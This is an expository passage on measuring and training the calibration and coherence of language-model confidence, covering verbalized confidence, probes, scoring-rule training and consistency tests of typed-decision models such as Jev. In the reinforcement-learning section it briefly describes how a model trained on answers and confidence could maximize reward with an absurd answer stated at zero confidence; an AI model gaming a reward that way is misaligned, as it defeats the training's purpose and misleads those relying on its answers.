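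This condition implies long-run calibration. Suppose the algorithm kept pricing statements from an easily generated sequence at 0.9 although only 70 percent of them were true. A trader could sell a share in each for 0.9 and pay out 0.7 on average, so its total profit would grow without limit at 0.2 per share. More precisely, suppose every statement in an easily generated sequence can be proved or disproved, and infinitely many of them are priced between $a$ and $b$. If the share of true statements among those converges, its limit lies between $a$ and $b$. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

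The prices also become coherent in the limit, meaning they obey the rules of probability. Each statement's price converges, and the limiting prices of a statement and its negation sum to one, although both prices could be 0.9 before then.

These theorems don't guarantee good probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether an algorithm meets their condition. An algorithm could therefore assign a price of 0.99 to every statement, true or false, for the first million days and still satisfy all of these theorems.

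## Confidence stated in numbers and words

A language model can also write its confidence next to its answer, as in "Canberra, 90 percent". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. The number is generated the same way as the answer. The model assigns probabilities to "90", "95" and every other possible continuation, and the software picks one. This process doesn't check the number against how often such answers are right.

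An evaluator can therefore measure three quantities for the same answer. The first is the written number, here 0.90. The second is the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to "Canberra" before writing it, and might be 0.60. The third comes from a probe, a small separate model that uses the language model's internal activity to estimate the chance that the answer is right, and might be 0.75. Each quantity has its own ECE and AUROC, and good results for one are weak evidence of good results for the others.

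Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced written confidence for language models in 2022. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they trained a model to state its average accuracy on groups of similar questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that popular chat models could state useful confidences without such training. On trivia questions, the confidences stated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for answer probabilities estimated from ten samples. Both methods were poorly calibrated on questions built around common misconceptions, with ECEs of 0.389 and 0.451 respectively. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and keeping the top one, cut the ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065.

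### Tests of stated confidence

The ConfidenceBench scores reported earlier are for written confidence. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without being there, such as the color of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

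ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model and Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. The two Brier scores are identical to three decimals, so this pair is weak evidence. The unknowable questions are more informative. Strong models said 25 percent, the confidence of a pure guess, but were right far more often than one time in four. The answer options probably contained clues that improved the models' guesses without raising their stated confidence.

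Whether a model is overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time, but they were overconfident on logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. For example, if accuracy falls from 95 percent on an easy test to 55 percent on a hard one, while confidence falls only from 90 to 75 percent, the model goes from 5 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

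Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies the difficulty without changing the task. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for every guess, so the evaluator can compare it with the stated one without waiting for outcomes. On the hardest version, where the guess must be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2 percent on average, but the true figure was 9.6 percent.

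The study also measured the slope of overconfidence against question difficulty. The slope would be about 1 for a model whose confidence did not vary with difficulty and 0 for one whose confidence tracked it perfectly. It was 0.996 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3, whose stated confidence averaged 80 percent, and 0.053 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The five reasoning models averaged a slope of 0.17 and an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.73 and 0.150 for the six chat models. A benchmark's average overconfidence therefore depends on its share of hard questions and does not carry over to a deployment with a different mix.

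### Round numbers and empty bins

Models tend to state their confidence in round, high numbers. On LifeEval, 91 percent of the chat models' confidences and 61 percent of the reasoning models' were rounded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three open models answered mathematics problems, fewer than 5 percent of their stated confidences were below 0.5.

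This makes ECE depend on details that evaluators rarely report. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and only ever states one of three values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 380 (95%) | 0.05 too low |
| 1.0 | 400 | 380 (95%) | 0.05 too high |

With ten equal bins, eight are empty. The last bin, from 0.9 to 1, holds 800 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 95 percent of them are right, so the ECE is 0. Michael and colleagues put reports of exactly 1 in a separate bin. This separates the 400 answers at 0.9 from the 400 at 1. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in each group, so the ECE becomes 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. With so few distinct values, an evaluator can skip binning and compare confidence with accuracy at each value.

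Round numbers also limit the choice of how many questions to defer. Unless this system defers everything, its coverage can only be 100, 80 or 40 percent. Lowering coverage from 80 to 40 percent does not improve accuracy, because answers stated at 0.9 are as accurate as those stated at 1. Some bins are also empty, so if the questions became harder and the model began to state 0.6, the evaluator would have no data on how often such answers are right.

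### How the measurement protocol changes the result

Published comparisons disagree about whether written confidence or token probability is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on what text precedes the answer when the evaluator computes its token probability. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. For each question, they held fixed the model's answer, its written confidence and the verdict on whether it was right, and computed the token probability of that answer after different preceding texts. One text was little more than the question, and another was the original prompt, which had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

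| Measure of confidence | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The written number had a higher AUROC than the token probability in the bare context, but a lower one in the original context. In all 20 combinations, the token probability ranked answers better after the original prompt than in the bare context. A change of scale alone would leave AUROC unchanged, so the context must have changed the order of the answers.

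The two ECEs are nearly equal even though the errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token probability was 0.149, which was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, which was above the accuracy in all 20. A deferral threshold chosen in one context is therefore useless in the other. The ECEs did change within individual combinations, and in 8 of the 20, which measure was better calibrated also changed, by more than sampling noise could explain.

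Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Adding a request for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, turned the written number's AUROC advantage of 0.153 into a slight disadvantage. This is likely because the model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so it gives a short answer little probability however sure it is (the problem of low covered mass again).

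When an answer has several tokens, the evaluator must also reduce their probabilities to one number. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 0.32, their geometric mean is 0.69, and the first token alone gives 0.90. Kim and Kang used the geometric mean. Switching to the first token changed the ECE difference between written and token confidence by 0.05 to 0.06 on average. Grading only exact matches as correct changed that difference by 0.18 in the bare context and hardly at all in the original context.

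The confidence a model writes depends on whose answer it is rating, so the test protocol affects the measurement. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. A correct reference answer received 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer from another model, and in 68 percent of the pairs it received the same or less. The spelling of an answer had a larger effect. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer received 0.114 more than another accepted form. Where a model had answered wrongly, its own wrong answer received about as much confidence as the correct one. A system that uses one model to check another's answers therefore needs a calibration set of answers from that other model. These results cover short answers without reasoning, although the shift between contexts also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

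### Accuracy signals inside the model

If a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, its internal activity may still contain a better one. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such a signal in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model's activity at one layer is a list of numbers, $h$, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of them, $w\cdot h$. They trained one probe to predict how often the model solves a question in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

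They then compared the two sets of weights by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A change in activity along the accuracy direction therefore has almost no effect on the output of the confidence probe. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but does not use it when it writes the number.

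The geometry supports a weaker conclusion than that. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. Orthogonal weights can still produce correlated outputs, because activity along both directions may rise and fall together from question to question. The result also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed each direction by subtracting the average activity in low cases from that in high ones, the similarity reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, and fell to −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same reply.

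Their intervention is better evidence that the written number leaves information unused. While the model writes its confidence, they add a multiple of the confidence direction to its activity, chosen so that the number should match the accuracy probe's recalibrated estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Each of these confidences is an average over 50 written numbers, which takes a lot of compute. A developer with access to the activity could use the probe's estimate directly.

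### Training with scoring rules

A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence more accurately. Proper scoring rules work well for this because the developer needs to know only which answers were right, not what confidence the model should have stated for each question.

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, applies the Brier score to the model's probabilities for the number it is about to write. Let $q_c$ be the probability of writing the confidence $c$, which can be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The penalty is the average Brier score over the numbers the model might write:

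$$\sum_{c} q_c\,(c-y)^2 .$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the identity used for the Brier score earlier gives an expected penalty of

$$p(1-p)+\sum_{c} q_c\,(c-p)^2 .$$

The sum is an average of squared errors, so the model minimizes it by putting all its probability on the number closest to $p$. If $p$ is 0.667, the model should always write 67 percent. A perfectly trained model therefore has no spread in these probabilities, so their spread does not measure doubt about the answer.

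Li and colleagues trained three open models on 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions, then tested them on five question sets. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen, although Qwen's ECE did not change on school mathematics. Average AUROC rose from 0.52–0.62 across the three models to 0.67–0.69.

Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a confidence, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. The reward is $\log c$ if the answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong, with a floor to avoid infinite penalties. The expected reward, $p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c)$, has the derivative

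$$\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c},$$

which is positive below $c=p$ and negative above it, so honest reporting earns the most. Stangel and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and then also tested it on medical and commonsense questions.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Medical | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
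| Commonsense | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

A probe trained on the same trivia questions had an ECE of 0.019 on trivia but 0.482 on the commonsense questions, so internal signals can transfer even less well than confidence that a model is trained to state. Some training runs also produced a model that always stated the same confidence, like system B in the first example.

Stangel and colleagues generate the answer first and train only the confidence. If they also trained the answer, the model could earn the highest possible reward by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of zero. Another method, RLCR, avoids this by adding a point for a right answer. Its reward is $y-(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This grows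 with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting $p$.

Honest reporting may earn the most and still be hard to learn. Wang, Luo and colleagues argue that the obstacle is the confidence prior, the distribution of values that a model states before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of writing value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for it and $J$ the average reward. If $\theta_i$ is the raw score that the model gives to $c_i$ before the softmax, then

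$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Training barely pushes the model toward a value it almost never writes, however high that value's expected reward. Suppose an answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 98 percent of its replies and 0.5 in the rest. With a Brier reward, the push toward 0.5 is 0.004. If the model wrote both values equally often, the push would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong.

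Training the open model Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE, but the model kept choosing among a few high confidence values. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percent but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7 percent. Despite this concentration, RLCR raised the model's average AUROC over eight mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidences. The target confidence for each reply is the average of the share of replies to that question that were right and the reply's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of 50 replies are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, and the average target across all 50 is 0.6. A model that reproduced these targets exactly would be underconfident at 0.8, where every reply is right,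 and overconfident at 0.3, where every reply is wrong, so the later reinforcement learning still has to correct these errors.

CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. In models trained on mathematics, ECE on general reasoning questions fell from 0.312 to 0.182 for RLCR and from 0.240 to 0.189 for Rewarding Doubt. The best of the five methods still had an ECE of 0.173 on these questions, compared with 0.086 for the best result on mathematics. Whatever reward was used in training, a developer should therefore measure calibration on the kind of questions the system will answer in deployment.

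### Phrases as distributions

Many systems say "likely" or "possible" instead of giving a number. To compute ECE, an evaluator can assign one probability to each phrase. Tian and colleagues took these probabilities from a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an ECE of 0.166 on science questions. When they instead used each phrase's average accuracy on separate questions, the ECE was 0.064.

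Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, object that a phrase covers a range of probabilities and that people differ about the range. They represent each phrase by a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, fitted to survey answers. Every use of a phrase then counts partly toward every bin. If $w_{nm}$ is the probability that the phrase in case $n$ assigns to bin $m$, and $y_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, the observed frequency in the bin is

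$$\text{acc}_m=\frac{\sum_n w_{nm}\,y_n}{\sum_n w_{nm}} .$$

The bin's confidence is the corresponding weighted average of the phrases' mean values within the bin, and its share of the cases is the average of $w_{nm}$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary ECE, and the two measures are equal if every phrase stands for a single number.

In one example, Wang, Lam and colleagues model "maybe" as the density $6s(1-s)$, centered on 0.5. Suppose a doctor says "maybe" in 100 cases, and the disease is present in 50. With two bins, half of each case's weight falls below 0.5, where the mean is 0.3125, and half above it, where the mean is 0.6875. The observed frequency is 0.5 in both bins because all 100 cases contribute equally to each. The gap between the mean and the observed frequency is therefore 0.1875 in each bin, which makes the ECE 0.1875. The 100 bins that Wang, Lam and colleagues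 use in their experiments give the same ECE.

If the doctor had said "50 percent", the ECE would have been 0. The difference arises because "maybe" covers a range of probabilities, so a doctor who always says it cannot reach zero, however often the disease is present. The measure is useful for comparing people or models that use the same phrases, but an evaluator should not compare its values with an ECE computed from numbers.

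The method also produces recommended changes in wording, because nobody can directly adjust the number behind a phrase. Wang, Lam and colleagues applied it to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the phrases in the X-ray report as forecasts and the more detailed CT report as the truth. One recommendation might be for a radiologist to replace 30 percent of the uses of "likely" with "maybe", without specifying which ones. If the radiologist picks them at random, the phrases may become better calibrated, but they will not separate sick patients from healthy ones any better.

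### Phrases that models and people read differently

A survey of how people interpret a probability phrase may not show what a model means by it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate eleven phrases from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but rated most of the others higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

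The upward shift may be larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely", but the extra difference was only about 2 points and of borderline statistical significance. Asking for an explanation made each model's ratings more consistent across tries but increased the differences between models. Using a single conversion table for all models would therefore introduce further errors.

How a model rates a phrase and how often it is right when it uses the phrase are also separate questions. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the second in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They used a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase, to convert the phrases in models' replies to numbers, then checked whether the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. The numbers did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. In the eighth, GPT-4o on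 school mathematics, they ranked the answers worse than chance.

VOCAL learns a value for each phrase from the model's record by minimizing the logarithmic score. It also keeps the values of similar phrases close together, because some phrases are rare. VOCAL can raise AUROC, which order-preserving recalibration of the human values could not do, because the learned values can rank the phrases differently. But the values describe one model on one mix of questions. They also help only a system that looks them up, since a person who reads "possible" still understands it in the usual way.

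### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a model's calibration by the forecasts a reader makes using its text. The reader sees a text $z$ and later faces a question $x$, such as which disease a patient has. The reader then assigns a probability $f(x,z)_y$ to each possible answer $y$. The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if these forecasts are calibrated, for example in the usual sense that the answers the reader considers most likely are right as often as their probabilities imply.

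The definition works for a paragraph that makes many claims and has no single confidence level. It also makes calibration depend on the reader. If a model writes "it is possible" about claims that are true half the time, its text is calibrated for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 50 percent and underconfident for one who takes it to mean 37 percent.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how often it appeared, then trained Llama to imitate these summaries. In the second step, they used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. They simulated the reader because human forecasts would have cost too much.

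The simulated reader judged each possible answer separately, so its probabilities did not have to sum to one. Because the logarithmic score favors inflated totals, the reward when $y$ is the right answer includes a penalty on the total:

$$\log f(x,z)_y-\lambda\,\Bigl|\,1-\sum_{k} f(x,z)_{k}\Bigr| , \qquad \lambda>1 .$$

Raising the total from 1 to $1+t$ gains $\log(1+t)$, which is less than $t$, and costs $\lambda t$, so inflation never pays.

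In tests on trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made better calibrated and at least equally accurate forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be factually accurate. The advantage also held for simulated readers on science questions, and an automated check of individual claims found it in biographies, a type of text not used in training. The evaluators used ECE instead of the logarithmic score because readers can give the right answer a probability of zero.

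The readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer. A doctor who combines the text with an examination of the patient will make different forecasts, and will use those to decide whether to act or ask a colleague. The calibration of those forecasts needs a separate test in which doctors can use everything they know.

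## Whether answers to linked questions fit together

A system is coherent if its answers to logically related questions obey the rules of probability. Suppose an evaluator asks a system about the same case in two ways, and it gives a probability of 0.7 to "the text supports this claim" and 0.6 to "the text does not support this claim". Exactly one of these statements is true, so the probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. Such incoherence can make a decision depend on how the question is worded. Software that publishes a claim when the first probability exceeds 0.5 would publish this one, while software that blocks a claim when the second exceeds 0.5 would block it.

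An ECE computed on only one form of question cannot reveal the problem. If the text supports 70 percent of the claims that receive 0.7, the ECE on the first form is zero, whatever the system answers to the second. Even testing both forms may not reveal it. Suppose an evaluator has 100 claims of each of two kinds.

| Kind of claim | Supported | Answer to "supported?" | Answer to "not supported?" | Sum |
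|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The second form always gets 0.5, which is calibrated because the text does not support 100 of the 200 claims. Both forms therefore have an ECE of 0, and the sums average one, even though each pair's sum is off by 0.2. If both forms are calibrated, their mean answers equal the shares of supported and unsupported claims, so the sums must average one, but individual pairs need not sum to one. An average sum other than one therefore proves that at least one form is miscalibrated, but the average can miss mismatches within pairs because those in opposite directions cancel.

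### Sure loss and the Brier score

The classic argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats a probability as the price at which a bettor will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A bettor who buys tickets on "the text supports the claim" and its negation, at prices of 0.7 and 0.6, pays 1.30. Only one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 0.30 whether or not the text supports the claim. At prices of 0.4 and 0.3, an opponent would buy both tickets from the bettor for 0.70 and collect 1, so the bettor again loses 0.30. In general, prices of $s$ for a statement and $n$ for its negation allow a sure loss of $|s+n-1|$ per pair of tickets.

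Most AI systems never place such bets, but incoherence also makes their answers less accurate. The Brier scores of the two answers add up to $(1-s)^2+n^2$ if the statement is true and $s^2+(1-n)^2$ if it is false. Lowering both answers by half of the excess, 0.15, reduces the total in either case.

| Answers | Penalty if true | Penalty if false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

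The coherent pair scores better by 0.045 whatever happens, so it dominates the incoherent one. The same correction works for any pair. Let $d=s+n-1$ and subtract $d/2$ from both answers. If the statement is true, the penalty falls by

$$d\,(s-1)+d\,n-\frac{d^2}{2}=d\,(s+n-1)-\frac{d^2}{2}=\frac{d^2}{2},$$

and the calculation for a false statement gives the same result. Dividing by the sum lacks this guarantee. Answers of 1 and 0.2 become 0.83 and 0.17, which raises the penalty from 0.040 to 0.056 if the statement is true. According to a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues, which Li, He and Li (2026) cite in *Beyond Calibration*, proper scoring rules in general allow some coherent forecast to dominate an incoherent one.

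### Typed-decision models

Coherence matters especially for typed-decision models, which return probabilities instead of prose. The user supplies a text and questions with a fixed set of possible answers. TypeSafe released the first prominent model of this kind, Jev, in September 2026. It handles yes/no questions, choices from a list, and scores on a scale (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). In an example from *What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026), a customer writes that a payout has failed again. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the message, 0.89 that the customer needs a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wants a refund. Software can use these numbers to route the message without interpreting any text.

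In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, promises calibrated probabilities with every answer. Almeida calls the training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, objects that the same probabilities can be calibrated for one company's emails and not for another's, so each company has to check them on its own labeled cases. Checking coherence requires no labels, since a probability of 0.7 for a statement conflicts with a probability of 0.6 for its negation whichever is true.

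### Ten questions about each item

Li and colleagues tested Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 160 items with three possible labels each, exactly one of which applies. For 100 items, the systems judged whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, they judged whether passages from a medical paper support a "yes" answer to a research question, support a "no" answer or leave the answer uncertain.

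For each label $X$, the systems answered three yes/no questions: whether the label is $X$, whether it is not $X$, and whether it is one of the other two. The probabilities of "yes" are $s$, $n$ and $d$, respectively. A tenth question asked which label applies, and $c$ is the probability of the answer $X$. If all ten answers come from a single distribution, then $s=c$, $n=d=1-s$, and the three values of $s$ sum to one.

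Li and colleagues read Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The first-token readout takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and divides each by their sum. That sum, the covered mass, had a median of 0.968, so little probability usually went to other words. In the written readout, the model writes its probabilities as numbers. They used this readout only for $s$ and $n$. The table shows how far, on average, the answers were from satisfying each rule.

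| Rule | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$X$" and "not $X$" sum to one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| "$X$" and "either of the others" sum to one | 0.054 | 0.343 | |
| The three single labels sum to one | 0.141 | 0.319 | |
| "Either of the others" equals the sum of those two labels | 0.138 | 0.158 | |
| "Not $X$" equals "either of the others" | 0.060 | 0.106 | |
| Yes/no answer equals multiple-choice answer | 0.091 | 0.131 | |

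They also tested the rule that no label should be more probable than a broader statement that includes it. Jev's probabilities broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4 percent of checks, and those from Qwen's first-token readout did so in 14.5 percent.

Part of any mismatch is random, because Jev returns slightly different answers to identical requests. Li and colleagues therefore asked every question twice and measured how much $s+n$ changed. The difference between two noisy values has $\sqrt2$ times the spread of one, so they divided the average change by $\sqrt2$. This gave a noise floor of 0.013, the mismatch that a coherent system with the same random variation would show. Jev's mismatch was 0.064, about five times as large, and sending all ten questions in one request did not reduce it.

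A system can also look coherent because its answers lie near 0 or 1, where there is little room for a mismatch. To rule this out, Li and colleagues selected the 253 negation pairs in which both systems gave $X$ nearly the same probability. On these pairs, the mismatch was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first-token readout. The gap also persisted when they excluded the labels that make "not $X$" a double negative, such as "not contradiction".

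Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions. In 196 of 480 pairs, the first-token readout favored "no" for both a statement and its negation. For example, it gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" an average of 0.42. The written readout favored "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. Its two probabilities missed a sum of one by more than 0.1 in 12 percent of pairs, compared with 19 percent for Jev, but its misses were much larger. Rounding probably explains this pattern, because about 70 percent of the written answers were either 0.05 or 0.95, and two such answers either sum to exactly one or miss it by 0.90. The same model produced both results, so its measured incoherence depends partly on the readout.

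Jev's three single-label probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Dividing them by their total did not bring them closer on average to its multiple-choice probabilities, which sum to one by design. The average gap between the two formats was 0.091 before this rescaling and 0.096 after it. The formats therefore differ in more than scale, and a deferral threshold tuned on one may not suit the other. TypeSafe's documentation warns that answers to separate questions need not satisfy rules such as summing to one.

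The study used only one wording for each kind of question. Jev's answers to "not $X$" and "either of the others", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060, about as much as its negation mismatch. Some of that mismatch may therefore come from sensitivity to wording in general rather than difficulty with negation. Qwen also answered without reasoning first, and Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly one. The Jev results are for version 1.13. In a later company post, *Jev*, TypeSafe announces an improved version, 1.14.0.

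### A bias that negation pairs cannot reveal

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the correct probabilities average one third for the single labels and two thirds for the statements that exclude one label. An evaluator can compare a system's averages with these values without knowing any of the right answers. Jev's single-label answers averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. Its "either of the others" answers averaged 0.043 too low, and its "not $X$" answers averaged 0.007 too high. Adding the three labels counts the single-label error three times, which is why they total 1.14. The two errors nearly cancel when "$X$" and "either of the others" are added.

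Earlier language models showed a related pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers in ways that should always give zero, including

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

and

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

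As in studies of people, the average deviation depended on the balance of plus and minus signs. The first expression has two of each, and people's answers to it average about zero. The second has one more plus than minus, and people's answers to it are too high. Larger models deviated less than smaller ones, though none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths connect the pattern to a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person imagines $N$ instances of a situation, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior belief centered on one half. If the person's underlying probability is $\theta$ and the prior has strength $\beta$, the average answer is

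$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, this is $0.8\,\theta+0.1$. Each term in a sum includes the constant 0.1, so an expression with one more added term than subtracted terms comes out 0.1 too high.

This bias cannot show up in a negation pair. An event with an underlying probability of 0.9 gets 0.82 and its negation gets 0.18, so the two still sum to one, but three equally likely labels get 0.367 each and sum to 1.10. An evaluator should therefore include questions with at least three exclusive answers. Jev's averages fit a pull toward one half in two of the three question forms, since its single-label answers were too high and its "either" answers too low by almost the same amount. Its "not $X$" answers do not fit, so this pull cannot be the whole explanation for Jev.

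### Broad categories and conditional probabilities

Many applications split a decision into steps. A bank's software might first decide whether a message concerns cards or loans and then choose among specific requests of that kind. For a specific label $\ell$ in a category $g$, the product rule requires

$$P(\ell)=P(g)\,P(\ell\mid g).$$

Joy (2026) tested this rule in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* on Jev and on Laya, an open model of the same type. For each of 2,500 texts, both models assigned probabilities to all the specific labels, then to the broad categories, and then to the labels within each category, assuming that category was correct. Multiplying a category's probability by a label's probability within that category gives a reconstructed probability for the label, which can be compared with the direct one.

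The probability a model gives a label directly can differ greatly from the one reconstructed from its answers to linked questions. For the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?", Laya directly gave the label "distance" a probability of 0.0001. But it gave the category "numeric" 0.966 and "distance" within that category 0.984, and multiplying these gives a reconstructed probability of 0.95.

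Joy measured the disagreement about broad categories with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant with 150 labels in ten categories, Jev's direct answers were right 91.0 percent of the time and almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.020. But the category probabilities implied by those answers were severely inconsistent with the ones Jev gave when asked about categories, with an average distance of 0.349.

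| Requests from CLINC150 | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reconstructed | ECE, direct | ECE, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% | 0.160 | 0.080 |

Reconstruction made Jev worse and Laya better, on this collection and on two others. Incoherence proves that something is wrong with at least one set of answers, but identifying which set requires labels. For Jev, the labels suggest that the problem is the broad question. Jev chose the right category only 68.3 percent of the time, but when it did, it picked the right label within that category 94.6 percent of the time. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. On a second collection of assistant requests, reconstruction raised Laya's accuracy from 23.8 to 33.0 percent but worsened its ECE from 0.046 to 0.124.

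Some of the disagreement may come from the category names. For "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev directly gave the correct label "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. The data set files that label under "banking", but Jev gave more probability to "utility" and none to "banking", so the reconstructed probability of the correct label was zero. A person might also call an electricity bill a utility matter. The two questions are then about slightly different events, and the mismatch is weak evidence about whether Jev has consistent beliefs. Software that reconstructs the probability by multiplying will still get the wrong answer.

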